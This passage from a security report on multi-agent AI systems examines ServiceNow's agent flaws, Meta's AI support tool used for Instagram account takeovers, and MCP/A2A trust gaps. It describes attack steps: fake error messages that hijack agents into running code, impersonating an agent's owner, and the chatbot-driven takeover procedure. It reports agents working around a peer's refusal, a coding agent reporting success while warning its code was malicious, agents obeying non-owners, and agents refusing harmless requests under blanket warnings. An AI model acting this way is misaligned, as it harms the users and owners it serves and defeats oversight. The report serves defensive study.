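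Costello considered this alone a fairly small risk, because replies went to an address the attacker didn't control and the attacker could mainly use it to send support staff misleading messages. AI agents made the risk critical, because through the same connection he could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even one that nobody had published to a channel. Posing as an administrator, he had the Record Management agent create an account and give it the administrator role.

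The agent's tool ran in supervised mode and requested confirmation. Costello couldn't see the request, but he knew it was coming and sent an approval, which the system accepted as the administrator's. Supervision therefore also assumes that the person who approves an action is the person whose authority the agent is using. That assumption would have held in the November attack, so supervision could have helped there.

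MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as allowing an unauthenticated user to impersonate another user and do anything that user is permitted to do. ServiceNow told CyberScoop that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw before the fix. In response to the flaw, the company replaced the secret and withdrew the Record Management agent, the more powerful agent in the November demonstration. That demonstration concerned a different problem, and customers can still build agents with the same powers.

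In both cases, someone who was not an administrator used an administrator's authority. BodySnatcher seems to have been treated differently because it broke a rule that nobody disputes: a stranger with only an email address must not be able to act as its owner. In the recruitment attack, the system identified everyone correctly but treated a piece of text as expressing the wrong person's wishes, and access lists don't cover that. Calling BodySnatcher a bug explains the difference less well, because the account linking also did what its settings prescribed. Costello supposes that ServiceNow chose those settings to make the connection seamless for users.

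BodySnatcher needed no account and no action by the victim, whereas the recruitment attack needs a user who can file tickets and an administrator who sets an agent to work on the right ticket. To fix BodySnatcher, ServiceNow could replace a secret and withdraw one agent with little effect on customers' work. Ending automatic teams to prevent the recruitment attack would change how agents cooperate for every customer who relies on them, which may have influenced the company's response.

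### What ServiceNow changed by 2026

The three defaults have probably not changed. ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents release notes*, which cover each patch of the Zurich release, list no change to automatic teams or discoverability. They do include a new way for an agent to get assistance from another while it is running, so ServiceNow was still developing the feature. *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, tells administrators to select the assistants "where the AI agent becomes discoverable", the same wording as in the May 2025 version. Administrators can still switch discoverability off for each agent.

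*ServiceNow AI Agents Security Risks*, a profile by the security vendor Adversa AI, covers flaws patched as late as February 2026 and still lists default team grouping as a weakness. This adds little evidence, because the profile cites the CVE entry and CyberScoop's article rather than a new test.

ServiceNow has strengthened the protections around the defaults. In March 2026, its *Configure prompt injection attack protection* listed "block and log" as the default response to a detected injection, except for Platform and custom skills. However, the company's overview of Guardian, updated the same day, still describes logging as the default and blocking as something to configure. Supervision remains a choice for each tool, according to *Add tools and information to an AI agent* (September 2026). In ServiceNow's developer kit, *AiAgent* lists "copilot" rather than "autopilot" as the default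 mode for a tool, which suggests that a new tool asks before acting unless its developer decides otherwise.

Two other changes in 2025 concerned permissions. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, explains that since September of that year administrators have had to specify who may discover and use each agent. This would not have stopped Costello's attack, because the person using the agents was an administrator who was allowed to use them.

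The second, role masking, became a required setting in December 2025. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents* defines the roles an agent may use as an intersection:

roles available to the agent = roles of the person who invoked it ∩ roles on the agent's approved list

Previously, an agent that ran as its user received all of that user's roles. A sensible list would leave out the administrator role, so an injection could no longer make a ticket-handling agent appoint a new administrator. It could probably still make the agent copy one ticket into another, because an agent that updates tickets needs a role that allows this. Preventing the copying would require a third term in the formula, for the rights of whoever wrote the ticket.

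Administrators can also bypass the requirement by ticking a box that allows all roles, which ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an agentic workflow* advises against. Chen describes the restriction as passing from a workflow to its agents and their tools, but not from one agent to another that it recruits. A customer who gives the categorising agent a very short list therefore shouldn't assume the list will also bind the agent it recruits.

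## Experiments in which agents obey other agents

Costello's demonstration showed that one ServiceNow agent could get another to act on text written by a stranger. It did not show how often this works, how much depends on the model, or whether the second agent would have done the same if a person had asked. Several research groups have studied these questions using agents they set up themselves.

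Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, a set of demonstrations that the security company released in July 2025, contains about the simplest case. Its engineers used Google's Agent Development Kit to build a system with an orchestrator, an agent that browses the web and an agent that runs code. The attack goes as follows:

1. The user asks the orchestrator to summarise a webpage.
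2. The orchestrator hands the task to the web agent.
3. The web agent opens the page, which an attacker controls.
4. Text on the page leads the web agent to pass a task to the code agent.
5. The code agent runs the attacker's program.

The user wanted a summary, but the system permits each of these handovers. The code agent treats tasks from the web agent as serving the user, though nothing in the web agent's job guarantees that they do. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so those have to come from the experiment its engineers were reproducing.

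### Control-flow hijacking

In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) named the attack control-flow hijacking. Control flow is the order in which a program's steps run. When the orchestrator is a language model, that order depends on what the other agents have reported so far.

Those reports mix data and metadata. Data is the content an agent was sent to get, such as the text of a document. Metadata, such as error messages and progress updates, describes how the work is going, and the orchestrator uses it to choose the next step. Because both arrive as text, an attacker can write a document that reads like an error message, and the agent that opens the document will pass the "error" on.

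In the basic attack, a user asks to see a file. The file agent returns the file's text, which looks like a notice that the file can't be displayed and has to be run as a program. The orchestrator treats this as an obstacle and tells the code agent to run the file, which also contains the attacker's code. Triedman and colleagues write a run of the system as a sequence of actions in which some agent Aₙ reads a document d. If the attacker replaces d with d′, the sequence becomes

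A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → the attacker's steps

Up to the reading of d′, the run is the one the user wanted.

The researchers tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with four models from 2024. In the main test, the user asked for a webpage, which led the system to try to download and run a file that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer. The researchers had altered the code agent so that it recorded the attempt and stopped. They ran each combination of two user requests and three styles of fake error ten times, so each figure below is based on 60 runs.

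| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper summarises these results as averages of 45–64%, but its three AutoGen averages don't match the AutoGen rows. They match the paper's figures for a different test, in which the malicious file was already on the user's computer, and the averages printed for that test match the rows above. The two sets of numbers were presumably swapped, and it isn't clear which set is mislabelled. The MetaGPT row doesn't have this problem, and its results depended heavily on the model, with 90% for GPT-4o and 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The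 form of the attack also mattered, as no AutoGen combination exceeded 37% when one webpage held both the fake error and the program.

GPT-4o provides the strongest evidence. When a user openly asked for the same malicious connection, systems running on GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried out the request, yet they ran the attacker's code in 58–90% of the hijacking runs in the table. The Gemini results are weaker evidence because those models often carried out plainly harmful user requests (41% of the time for Flash and 37% for Pro).

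The difference makes sense given what each agent had to decide. The file agent had to read a file and return its contents. The orchestrator saw an error and a remedy for it. The code agent was told to run a file, which is its job. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will refuse only if a request looks harmful, and here the harm was spread over three ordinary requests. In terms of the matching condition, the orchestrator assumed that a status report describes the state of the work, but the file agent guaranteed only to return what the file said.

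The attack also worked in AutoGen's Round-Robin setting, at least as well as under most other orchestrators, even though the agents there take turns in an order fixed at the start and no document can change who acts next. All the agents see part of the history of what the others have done. The attack seems to need only a code agent that treats this shared history as its instructions, though controlling which agent acts next may help.

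Triedman and colleagues present hijacking as a new class of attack, partly because three older prompt injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs on the same systems. Trail of Bits calls it a variant of prompt injection, which fits better with the definition given earlier. The old and new attacks differed in wording as well as target, so the low success rate shows only that three well-known wordings had stopped working, not that the agents could resist injection in general.

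Sometimes an agent recognised the danger, but the system went ahead anyway. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment that nobody should run it, and the code executor ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent put warnings in the code but reported success to the orchestrator, which ordered it to run the code. A refusal protects a system only if the other agents treat it as final, and these orchestrators treated it as a problem to work around. The researchers describe such runs individually and don't say how common they were.

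### The same request from a user and from another agent

Nothing in the hijacking experiment isolates the effect of who makes a request. Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover*, tried to do this. They took a command that installs malware and delivered it to a model in three ways:

- The user gave it directly to an agent that could type commands into a terminal.
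- The agent came across it in a document, as hidden text, while answering an innocent question.
- One agent read the poisoned document and then called a second agent, which had access to the terminal.

The agents had the same internal structure and similar system prompts (the developer's standing instructions to a model), so any difference in behaviour should come from the source of the command.

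The first version of the paper, from July 2025, covered 17 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models. A later version covered 18 models, nearly all of which were also in the first.

| Source of the command | Models that ran it, first version | Models that ran it, later version |
|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Document | 9 of 17 (52.9%) | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
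| Another agent | 14 of 17 (82.4%) | 18 of 18 (100%) |

In the first version, ten models refused to run the command when the user asked, but eight of those ten ran it when another agent asked. By contrast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger of two Qwen models refused the command from another agent but ran it when they found it in a document.

In the later version, the researchers tried six prompts on each model and counted the model as vulnerable if any succeeded, so the rise to 100% does not mean that the models got worse. This rule pushes every figure up. If each prompt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of six works is 1 − (1 − p)⁶. A model on which each prompt had a 30% chance of working would therefore have an 88% chance of counting as vulnerable. The rule is reasonable for a defender, since attackers can try again, but poor for comparing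 sources. Under it, the gap between users and peers shrank from 41 percentage points to 6.

The paper's results for individual prompts are more informative. Combined, they give a success rate of about 74% for commands from the user, 58% for commands in documents and 81% for commands from another agent. One of the six prompts failed on half the models when it came from another agent.

Nearly all of the difference between user and peer prompts comes from the four models that refused the user most often: Llama 4, Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together they ran the command for 6 of 24 user prompts and 18 of 24 peer prompts. The other 14 models complied slightly less often with peers than with users. Some of the four models' increase may be chance, because models with the lowest scores on one test tend to score closer to average on the next. Even so, a security-minded developer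 would choose these cautious models, and most of the protection they offered against users was missing when the prompt came from a peer.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy. Their design doesn't quite establish this, because more than the sender changed between conditions. In the first version, the user asked the agent to judge whether the text looked malicious and to run it only if it seemed safe, but nobody asked the second agent to make that judgement. In the later version, the user's message surrounded the command with odd spelling or loud demands for immediate action, and the calling agent passed on only the command. The second agent's system prompt also included a statement that other agents would call on it to complete operations. A cleaner test would have a user and another agent send the same bare command under the same system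 prompt.

The results also fit the more modest explanation that models judge a request partly by how it is presented, and that a request tends to look more legitimate after another agent has passed it on. This is hardly more reassuring, because the calling agent, by doing its job well, removes the clues that the second agent would need, much as the accurate summary did in the earlier example of the supplier's bank details.

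### Who is speaking?

In these laboratory tests, the second agent knew that it was dealing with another agent, but agents that share email and chat with many people have to work out for themselves who is talking to them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a Discord chat server, file storage and unrestricted use of a command line, and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break them. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were looking for single counterexamples and did not estimate failure rates. Most of the speakers were people, so the study is better evidence of how agents identify whoever is talking to them than of how they treat each other.

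Each agent had an owner. One researcher changed their Discord display name to match that of the owner of Ash, a Kimi agent. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash's suspicion didn't carry over to the new conversation, and it accepted the researcher as its owner. It followed their instructions to delete the files that held its memory and operating instructions, and to reassign administrative access. Several people had tried to impersonate an owner before someone found this method. A researcher later used it to make Ash email its whole contact list a fabricated accusation against someone.

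Researchers often didn't need to impersonate anyone to get agents to obey them. The two Claude agents listed, created and transferred files for a researcher who had no authority over them. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to him, after he said he was running out of time. When a request didn't seem obviously harmful, the agents tended not to ask whether the person was entitled to make it.

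In the clearest case of one agent passing a problem on to others, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the researcher, who could still edit the document, added "holidays" with special rules. Ash then followed the rules, tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and sent one of them the link without being asked. Shapira and colleagues do not report that any of the shutdown attempts succeeded. Because the researcher's instructions reached Ash through its own memory, checking the speaker's identity would not have caught them. Another agent, Flux, mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second Flux and started posting its source code so that the two could compare.

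The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. One refused more than a dozen variations on a fake system override, as well as a request to broadcast hidden instructions to other agents. The Claude agents, Doug and Mira, both rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. But they had weak grounds for rejecting it. They asked the Discord account to confirm that it was genuine, which an impostor would also have done, and each treated the other's agreement as further evidence, although both relied on the same account.

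In one case, an agent's trust in another agent improved security. Doug warned Mira that a researcher's request to move a file fit the pattern of an attempt to probe their systems. Mira had already complied, but it accepted the warning and promised to refuse such requests in future. If Mira had ignored other agents, it would have been safer from Ash's constitution but would not have learned from Doug's warning.

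### What wariness costs

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured that trade-off in a simulated chemistry laboratory run by seven agents with different roles, such as manager and robot engineer. Once the agents had started on a normal research task, the researchers sent one of them a message designed to make the laboratory mix chemicals that explode. They did not send it to the manager or to the engineer who controlled the robot, so the message had to spread from agent to agent to do any damage.

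They compared four ways to make the agents warier. Two were general warnings in the system prompt. The "passive" warning told the agents to beware of suspicious messages, and the "active" one also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two were "vaccines", false memories in which the agent had already received a malicious request on an unrelated matter. In the passive vaccine the agent had refused the request, and in the active one it had also alerted the other agents.

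To see whether the defences also made agents refuse harmless requests, the researchers separately gave agents harmless but unusual requests and counted how many they accepted. The table shows averages over five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For each model and defence, the researchers ran 36 simulations of the attack and made 180 harmless requests.

| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
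|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

General warnings prevented about half of the explosions but made agents refuse a large share of legitimate work. This tradeoff was most extreme in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With active instructions it had no explosions, compared with about one run in five without them, but it accepted only 16.7% of harmless requests, down from 91.7%. GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse on both security and cooperation, with explosions becoming more common under either kind of instruction. Measuring only security would have made the instructions look like the best choice for GPT-4o and hidden the drop in cooperation.

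The vaccines had almost no downside on average. Perhaps this is because an example shows a model what an attack looks like, while a general warning doesn't specify what to be suspicious of. Their protection was uneven, however. GPT-4o mini blew up the laboratory half the time with or without the passive vaccine.

There are reasons to doubt that the vaccines solve the problem without drawbacks. The attacks were simple, and nobody adapted them to get around a vaccine. A simulation also counted as safe whenever there was no explosion, even if the only reason was that the agents had stopped talking to one another. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that willingness to accept odd requests is a rough measure of cooperation. Cooperation involves more than compliance, and a good colleague would question some odd requests.

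Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, presented an alternative to warier models: controls that operate where messages pass between agents. They report that four such controls together cut the success rate of injections from 31.2% to 4.2% on a system of six agents. Their workshop slides don't give the number of trials or name the models, so readers can't tell which generation of AI these rates describe.

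One of their controls combines signed messages with provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from, and they report that it reduced injections between agents by 91%. The provenance probably matters more than the signature. In their opening scenario, a compliance agent reads a tool's output, follows an instruction hidden in it, and sends the orchestrator an approval. The approval's signature would be valid, so only a record that the approval derives from untrusted text would give the orchestrator a reason to stop.

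However, controls also rest on trust assumptions. In another demonstration, Trail of Bits gave the web agent a security check for text from webpages. The engineers got past the check by putting the instruction in the web address that the user pasted in, because the check was built on the assumption that hostile text could come only from a page. The company recommends using ordinary code to enforce rules about which agents may call which others. CaMeL, covered in a later section, takes this approach much further.

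### Were the permissions too broad?

A sceptic could say that these researchers created the danger they found, because they gave agents a command line and let them act without anyone's approval.

This is a fair description of *Agents of Chaos*, in which some agents had administrator rights on their machines. It is less fair to Triedman and colleagues, who changed the frameworks' default settings as little as possible; AutoGen's default team already included an agent that runs code. But they chose frameworks that need little configuration and left out the highly customisable ones aimed at businesses, where a developer might have restricted the agents more. Their results describe what people get if they install such a system and start using it.

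Lupinacci and colleagues tested the objection on three of their models by replacing the terminal with narrower tools. With a tool meant only for checking whether another computer responds, commands from users and documents still got through, because the models passed along extra commands together with the address. The attack through another agent failed because the second agent passed on only the address, which was all the tool needed. With this tool, the extra agent made the system safer, which is the opposite of the paper's headline finding. When the researchers switched to a tool based on a file-search program that can also launch other programs, the attack through another agent worked on all three models.

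The objection is therefore right that the damage depends on what the receiving agent's tools can do. A developer who gives an agent a tool that accepts only an address removes most of the harm in obeying the wrong request. But narrow permissions don't help the agent tell who made a request. The ServiceNow agents needed only permission to read and update tickets to leak one, and help-desk work requires that permission.

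The age of the models is a better reason for caution about the numbers. Triedman and colleagues, Lupinacci and colleagues, and Peigné and colleagues all measured their rates on models from 2024 and 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Plain injections mostly failed in Ye and colleagues' 2026 experiments, so rerunning the same attacks today might well produce lower rates. A rerun would also need new attacks, because in the hijacking experiment old injection templates had stopped working on models that a new fake error message could still fool.

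## Meta's support assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

Costello attacked a ServiceNow system he had set up himself, and the experiments that followed took place in laboratories. In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of real Instagram accounts through an AI support tool. Meta, which owns Instagram, says the tool worked properly.

Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025 and rolled it out widely in March 2026. Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), which the company updated for the launch, lists password resets among the tasks the assistant could do itself. The company also began offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in to Facebook or Instagram, starting with select cases in the United States and Canada. These people can't prove who they are by logging in, so whoever helps them needs another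 way to verify that they own the account.

### How the takeovers worked

At the end of May, instructions for taking over accounts spread on the messaging service Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video of the method, and Schneier (2026), in *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, quotes a similar account:

1. The attacker uses a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the account owner's home.
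2. The attacker opens a chat with the assistant to recover the owner's account.
3. The attacker asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which the attacker controls.
4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker copies it into the chat.
5. The assistant offers a button to reset the password.

The code shows that the person in the chat can read the new inbox, but not that this person owns the Instagram account.

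404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* links the method to takeovers of accounts belonging to the Obama White House, the cosmetics chain Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers posted pro-Iranian images on two of these accounts and claimed to have seized short account names worth more than half a million dollars.

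The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May. An even spread over that period would be about 450 accounts a day, but the listing doesn't show how many were affected each day.

In its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta says it counted people whose password someone reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to a phone), and whose account an unauthorised person had probably entered. Meta calls the number an upper bound because some of these people may have reset their own passwords. The email check may also have failed for people whose two-factor authentication then kept the attacker out, but the count excludes them, so it is an upper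 bound only on takeovers.

Both dates are somewhat uncertain. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) cites Telegram messages, reviewed by 404 Media, which suggest that the flaw was several months old. Meta's spokesperson said on 1 June that the problem was fixed, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that more users lost access the next day and that people on Telegram claimed the method still worked. Those people were advertising stolen accounts, so they had a reason to exaggerate.

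Meta says that on 31 May it disabled the tool and cancelled the reset links obtained through it. It then required the affected users to authenticate again. It promised to fix the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery processes across its platforms. A week after the letter, Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) told users that the company had fixed the bug.

### "Functioned as intended"

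In its letter, Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". It blames a bug "in a separate code path" that kept the system from properly verifying that the email address matched the one on the account. The system sent a reset link to the stranger's address when it should have rejected the request.

Whether the tool worked depends on where one draws its boundaries, as with WPA2. Meta first places the vulnerability in an AI-assisted recovery system called High Touch Support, then uses the same name for the tool it says worked properly. Disabling the tool also took the faulty code path out of use, so the two were closely connected. High Touch Support failed if the name covers everything between the request and the reset, but it may well have done its job if the name covers only the part that talks to users and passes on their requests.

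Meta hasn't explained what each part relied on, but the outcome narrows it down. Suppose that a person r asks to reset the password of account a through email address x. A safe reset needs two facts:

- controls(r, x): the person can read mail sent to x;
- registered(x, a): x was on the account before the person asked for help.

The one-time code confirmed that the requester controlled the address, but nothing confirmed that the address belonged to the account. The chat component presumably relied on the recovery software to reject a wrong address. The recovery software either checked the address badly or treated it as already checked.

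Meta's promise to "fix the authentication check" suggests that a check existed but didn't work because of a bug. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* (2026) goes further than Meta's letter and states that the check never ran. If there was such a bug, a simple test of the whole system would have exposed it. A tester could have requested a reset to an address that wasn't on the account and seen whether a link arrived.

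The videos suggest a missing requirement instead. In them, the attacker asks to link a new address, which never matches the one on file. Meta may have intended the tool to do this for people who had lost access to their old inbox. In that case, a matching check would have made the feature useless, and the designers needed to require some other proof of ownership. If Meta never intended the tool to link new addresses, the claim that it "functioned as intended" is wrong. The letter mentions only reset links and doesn't explain the linking of new addresses.

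The most likely answer is both. A check failed, and it seems nobody had required the tool to have proof of ownership before it offered the reset. Outsiders can't settle this without the specification. They also have reason to be cautious about Meta's description, because the company had an interest in locating the fault outside its AI. According to Stack Overflow, Meta launched an agent that takes payments for businesses the same week it disabled the support tool. In its later notice to users, Meta blamed "a bug in our account recovery system" and didn't repeat the claim that the tool worked.

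### A hypothetical system of several agents

Meta has not made its architecture public or disclosed in its letter whether one model or several handled a request. In *Imagining the Instagram Recovery Exploit as a Multi-Agent Composition Issue*, written shortly after the takeovers became known, the blogger joe-b-security described a hypothetical system in which three agents each do their own job and still produce the same result. The blogger did not know how Meta's system was implemented and chose this design because it would lead to the reported outcome.

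In this model, a support agent talks to the user, a risk agent assesses the session, and a recovery agent makes the changes. The recovery agent uses two ordinary services, one that stores account details and one that sends email.

| Part | What it knows | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | The address is new and came from the person asking for the reset. | Passes on the account and the address. | Later steps will check the address. |
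| Risk agent | The session's location and device look normal. | Reports that the risk is acceptable. | Someone has already validated the address. |
| Recovery agent | A reset gives full control to whoever holds the new address. | Sends the code, links the address and resets the password. | The address is valid, and the risk report covers the whole request. |
| Account service | The address on file is a different one. | Stores the new address. | (The blogger gives no assumption for it.) |

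Together, the facts in the second column would make anyone suspicious, but no agent has all of them, because each passes on its conclusion without the evidence. The risk agent checks only the session, but it reports "risk acceptable", and the recovery agent takes this to cover the email address too. The support agent gives an address for the code without saying who supplied it. In Lupinacci and colleagues' experiments, the calling agent similarly passed on a command without the odd wording around it.

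The task also changes from helping a locked-out owner to sending a code to the address in the message. Once the recovery agent has linked that address, any warning meant for the owner goes to the attacker.

In March, Meta (2026) described an AI system that had stopped an account takeover by connecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, changes that "in isolation, look harmless" to a human reviewer. Attackers who used a VPN to imitate the owner's location removed the first of these clues.

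The blogger's argument that each agent's decision is defensible in isolation is convincing for the support and risk agents but less so for the recovery agent. A reviewer who knew that the recovery agent could hand over an entire account ought to ask how it checks that the address is right, even without seeing the other two agents. The blogger's model also differs from Meta's explanation, in which one code path had a bug. The model shows how a takeover could happen without a bug, but it isn't evidence that this one did.

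### One assistant with too much authority

Other commentators explained the attack without assuming that several agents were involved. Willison (2026), whose rule about a model's privileges David C passed on, wrote that Meta had given a chatbot the ability to "fast-forward through the entire account recovery process". He thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection. Under this report's definition it doesn't count, because the attacker was the user and openly asked for something the assistant could do.

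SecurityWeek calls this a classic confused deputy, since the assistant had access to Meta's account management systems and used it for people who had no right to the accounts. Willison's rule would have prevented that. A stranger in a chat has no authority over an account until they prove they own it, so the assistant shouldn't have any before then either.

This explanation requires fewer assumptions than the three-agent model, and nothing Meta has published contradicts it. But password resets were one of the assistant's advertised purposes, so Meta couldn't remove that power without giving up much of what the tool was for. The explanation also doesn't account for why the system accepted an unregistered address. The blogger concedes that a single model with the same tools could make the same mistake, but thinks splitting the work makes the mistake easier to make and harder to notice. It isn't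 possible to tell from this incident whether that is true.

Stack Overflow suggests that the missing safeguard used to be a human support worker, who would have sensed a problem and refused when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's recovery email. Some would have, but attackers can also talk human support staff into giving them access, according to Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security. Meta says software was supposed to make this check, so the company was apparently not relying on anyone's intuition.

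Meta has probably blocked this tactic, but Schneier expects many others that nobody can block as a class. He considers language-model chatbots too untrustworthy for account recovery. He is right if the chatbot decides who owns an account, but an attacker gains much less by persuading it if other software makes that decision and the chatbot can't override it.

### A check outside the conversation

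A short piece of ordinary code could make that decision. Let F₀(a) be the set of email addresses on account a when the recovery session begins. The rule is:

send a reset for account a to address x only if x ∈ F₀(a)

The attacker chooses x but cannot control F₀(a), which comes from Meta's records. If one assistant did everything, the rule belongs in the function that the assistant calls to send a reset. In the three-agent model, it belongs in the code that carries out the recovery agent's request. In both cases, the check must run automatically before every reset, because an attacker might be able to persuade an agent to skip it if the agent had the choice.

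The timing of the check also matters. If the system first links the new address, as in the videos, and then checks whether that address is on the account, the check passes and the attacker gets in.

Stack Overflow's illustrative code instead requires the person to be logged in as the account's owner. That rule would make sense for changing an email address in the settings menu, but in a recovery tool it would turn away the locked-out owners the tool is meant to help.

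A commenter on Schneier's post suggests letting the reset function send mail only to addresses that the owner has already set up securely. If the function looks up the address itself, the chatbot never needs to supply one, and an attacker has nothing to change. This design resembles the narrow tool in Lupinacci and colleagues' tests.

These designs make recovery harder for people who have lost access to their old inbox. They would need another way to prove ownership before linking a new address, such as the selfie video that Meta introduced in 2025 as an optional recovery method. The designs also assume that whoever reads mail at the registered address is still the account's owner, so a thief who has already broken into that inbox would pass the check.

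Two-factor authentication protected accounts even though the email check failed. Meta's letter indicates that a new password wasn't enough to enter those accounts, and according to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method didn't work on accounts with two-factor authentication. The login system required its own proof of identity even after a successful password reset.

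## Agent protocols that leave trust to the implementer: MCP and A2A

ServiceNow's agents find one another through the company's own software, but agents and tools from different companies need a shared way to connect. Two public standards have become popular for this. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an AI application to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). It later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with Block and OpenAI (TechInformed, *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*).

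### What MCP specifies

In MCP, the AI application is called the host. It contains clients, which send requests to servers, and each server offers tools, such as a search of a company's database. The server supplies a list of its tools with descriptions, which the model uses to choose one. The client then sends the server the model's choice and the arguments the model has filled in, such as a search term or a web address. The model then reads whatever the server returns.

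According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), MCP was designed for a single AI application that talks to a server process on the same computer through a connection called STDIO. The revision of 28 July 2026, the largest since the launch, adapts the protocol to servers that many clients reach over a network. *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* (Kale, 2026) explains that client and server no longer begin with a handshake that opens a session. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's details, so any copy of a server can answer it.

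Authorisation is still optional. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies that implementations that support authorisation over HTTP "SHOULD" follow its rules. Those that use STDIO "SHOULD NOT" follow them, and instead take credentials from their environment. This is close to what Miller and colleagues call ambient authority, because a local server can use any credentials in its environment for any call, regardless of whose text prompted the model to make it.

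Another risk of STDIO is that the host starts the server by running a command on the user's computer, so anyone who can change the command can choose what the computer runs. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a single design flaw in this transport that, according to Kale, put as many as 200,000 servers at risk. That figure is an upper limit on exposed servers, not a count of attacks. It is far above the 12,520 MCP services that a Censys scan found on the public internet the same month, presumably in part because such a scan can't detect a program running on someone's laptop. If the host is supposed to run whatever its configuration lists, an attack through the configuration doesn't violate the design, and the dispute is about who should have protected the configuration.

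For servers that do use authorisation, the rules are stricter. They build on OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to a service through a token instead of a password. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires a client to name the server for which it wants a token, and requires servers to validate the tokens they receive. In effect, server s should accept a token only if

audience(token) = s

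Without this check, a malicious server could take the token a user gave it and present it to the user's payroll server. The check protects users only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". That server issues the tokens and may belong to someone else.

A valid token also doesn't show that a particular call is a good idea. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*, an article from the vendor Permit.io, argues that deciding whether each call should run requires a separate policy check. Permit.io has a commercial interest in this distinction, but the distinction is real. In the earlier example of the supplier's bank details, agent 2 could have held a valid token when it paid the wrong account.

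Under the July revision, a server that needs to remember its work between calls can give the client a handle, a string that the client sends back later. Kale warns that the handle is text in the conversation, so an attacker could use prompt injection to read it or plant a different one. Hardy's capability was also a reference that carried authority, but nobody could forge it. A server that accepts any handle it recognises gives authority to text that strangers may be able to read or write. Developers now need to make the server check on every request that the handle belongs to the caller.

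### Instructions added during an A2A session

In A2A, an agent's owner publishes an AgentCard describing the agent and its skills. Other agents, including those from other organisations, can read the card and delegate tasks to that agent. The card contains only the owner's claims, and a rogue agent can copy a legitimate agent's name and skills. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research group, stresses that A2A is stateful, meaning agents can remember earlier messages in a session and exchange several more before the task is finished.

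Unit 42 used this feature in an attack it calls agent session smuggling. A financial assistant could access a user's investment portfolio and buy shares. The attacker controlled a remote research assistant. When the user asked for market news, the financial assistant delegated the request to the research assistant.

In one demonstration, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions before delivering the news. The financial assistant answered them, gradually revealing its instructions, its list of tools and the user's conversation history. In the other, the research assistant sent extra "requirements" for the task, and the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for. In an ordinary chat program, the user would probably have seen only the news summary.

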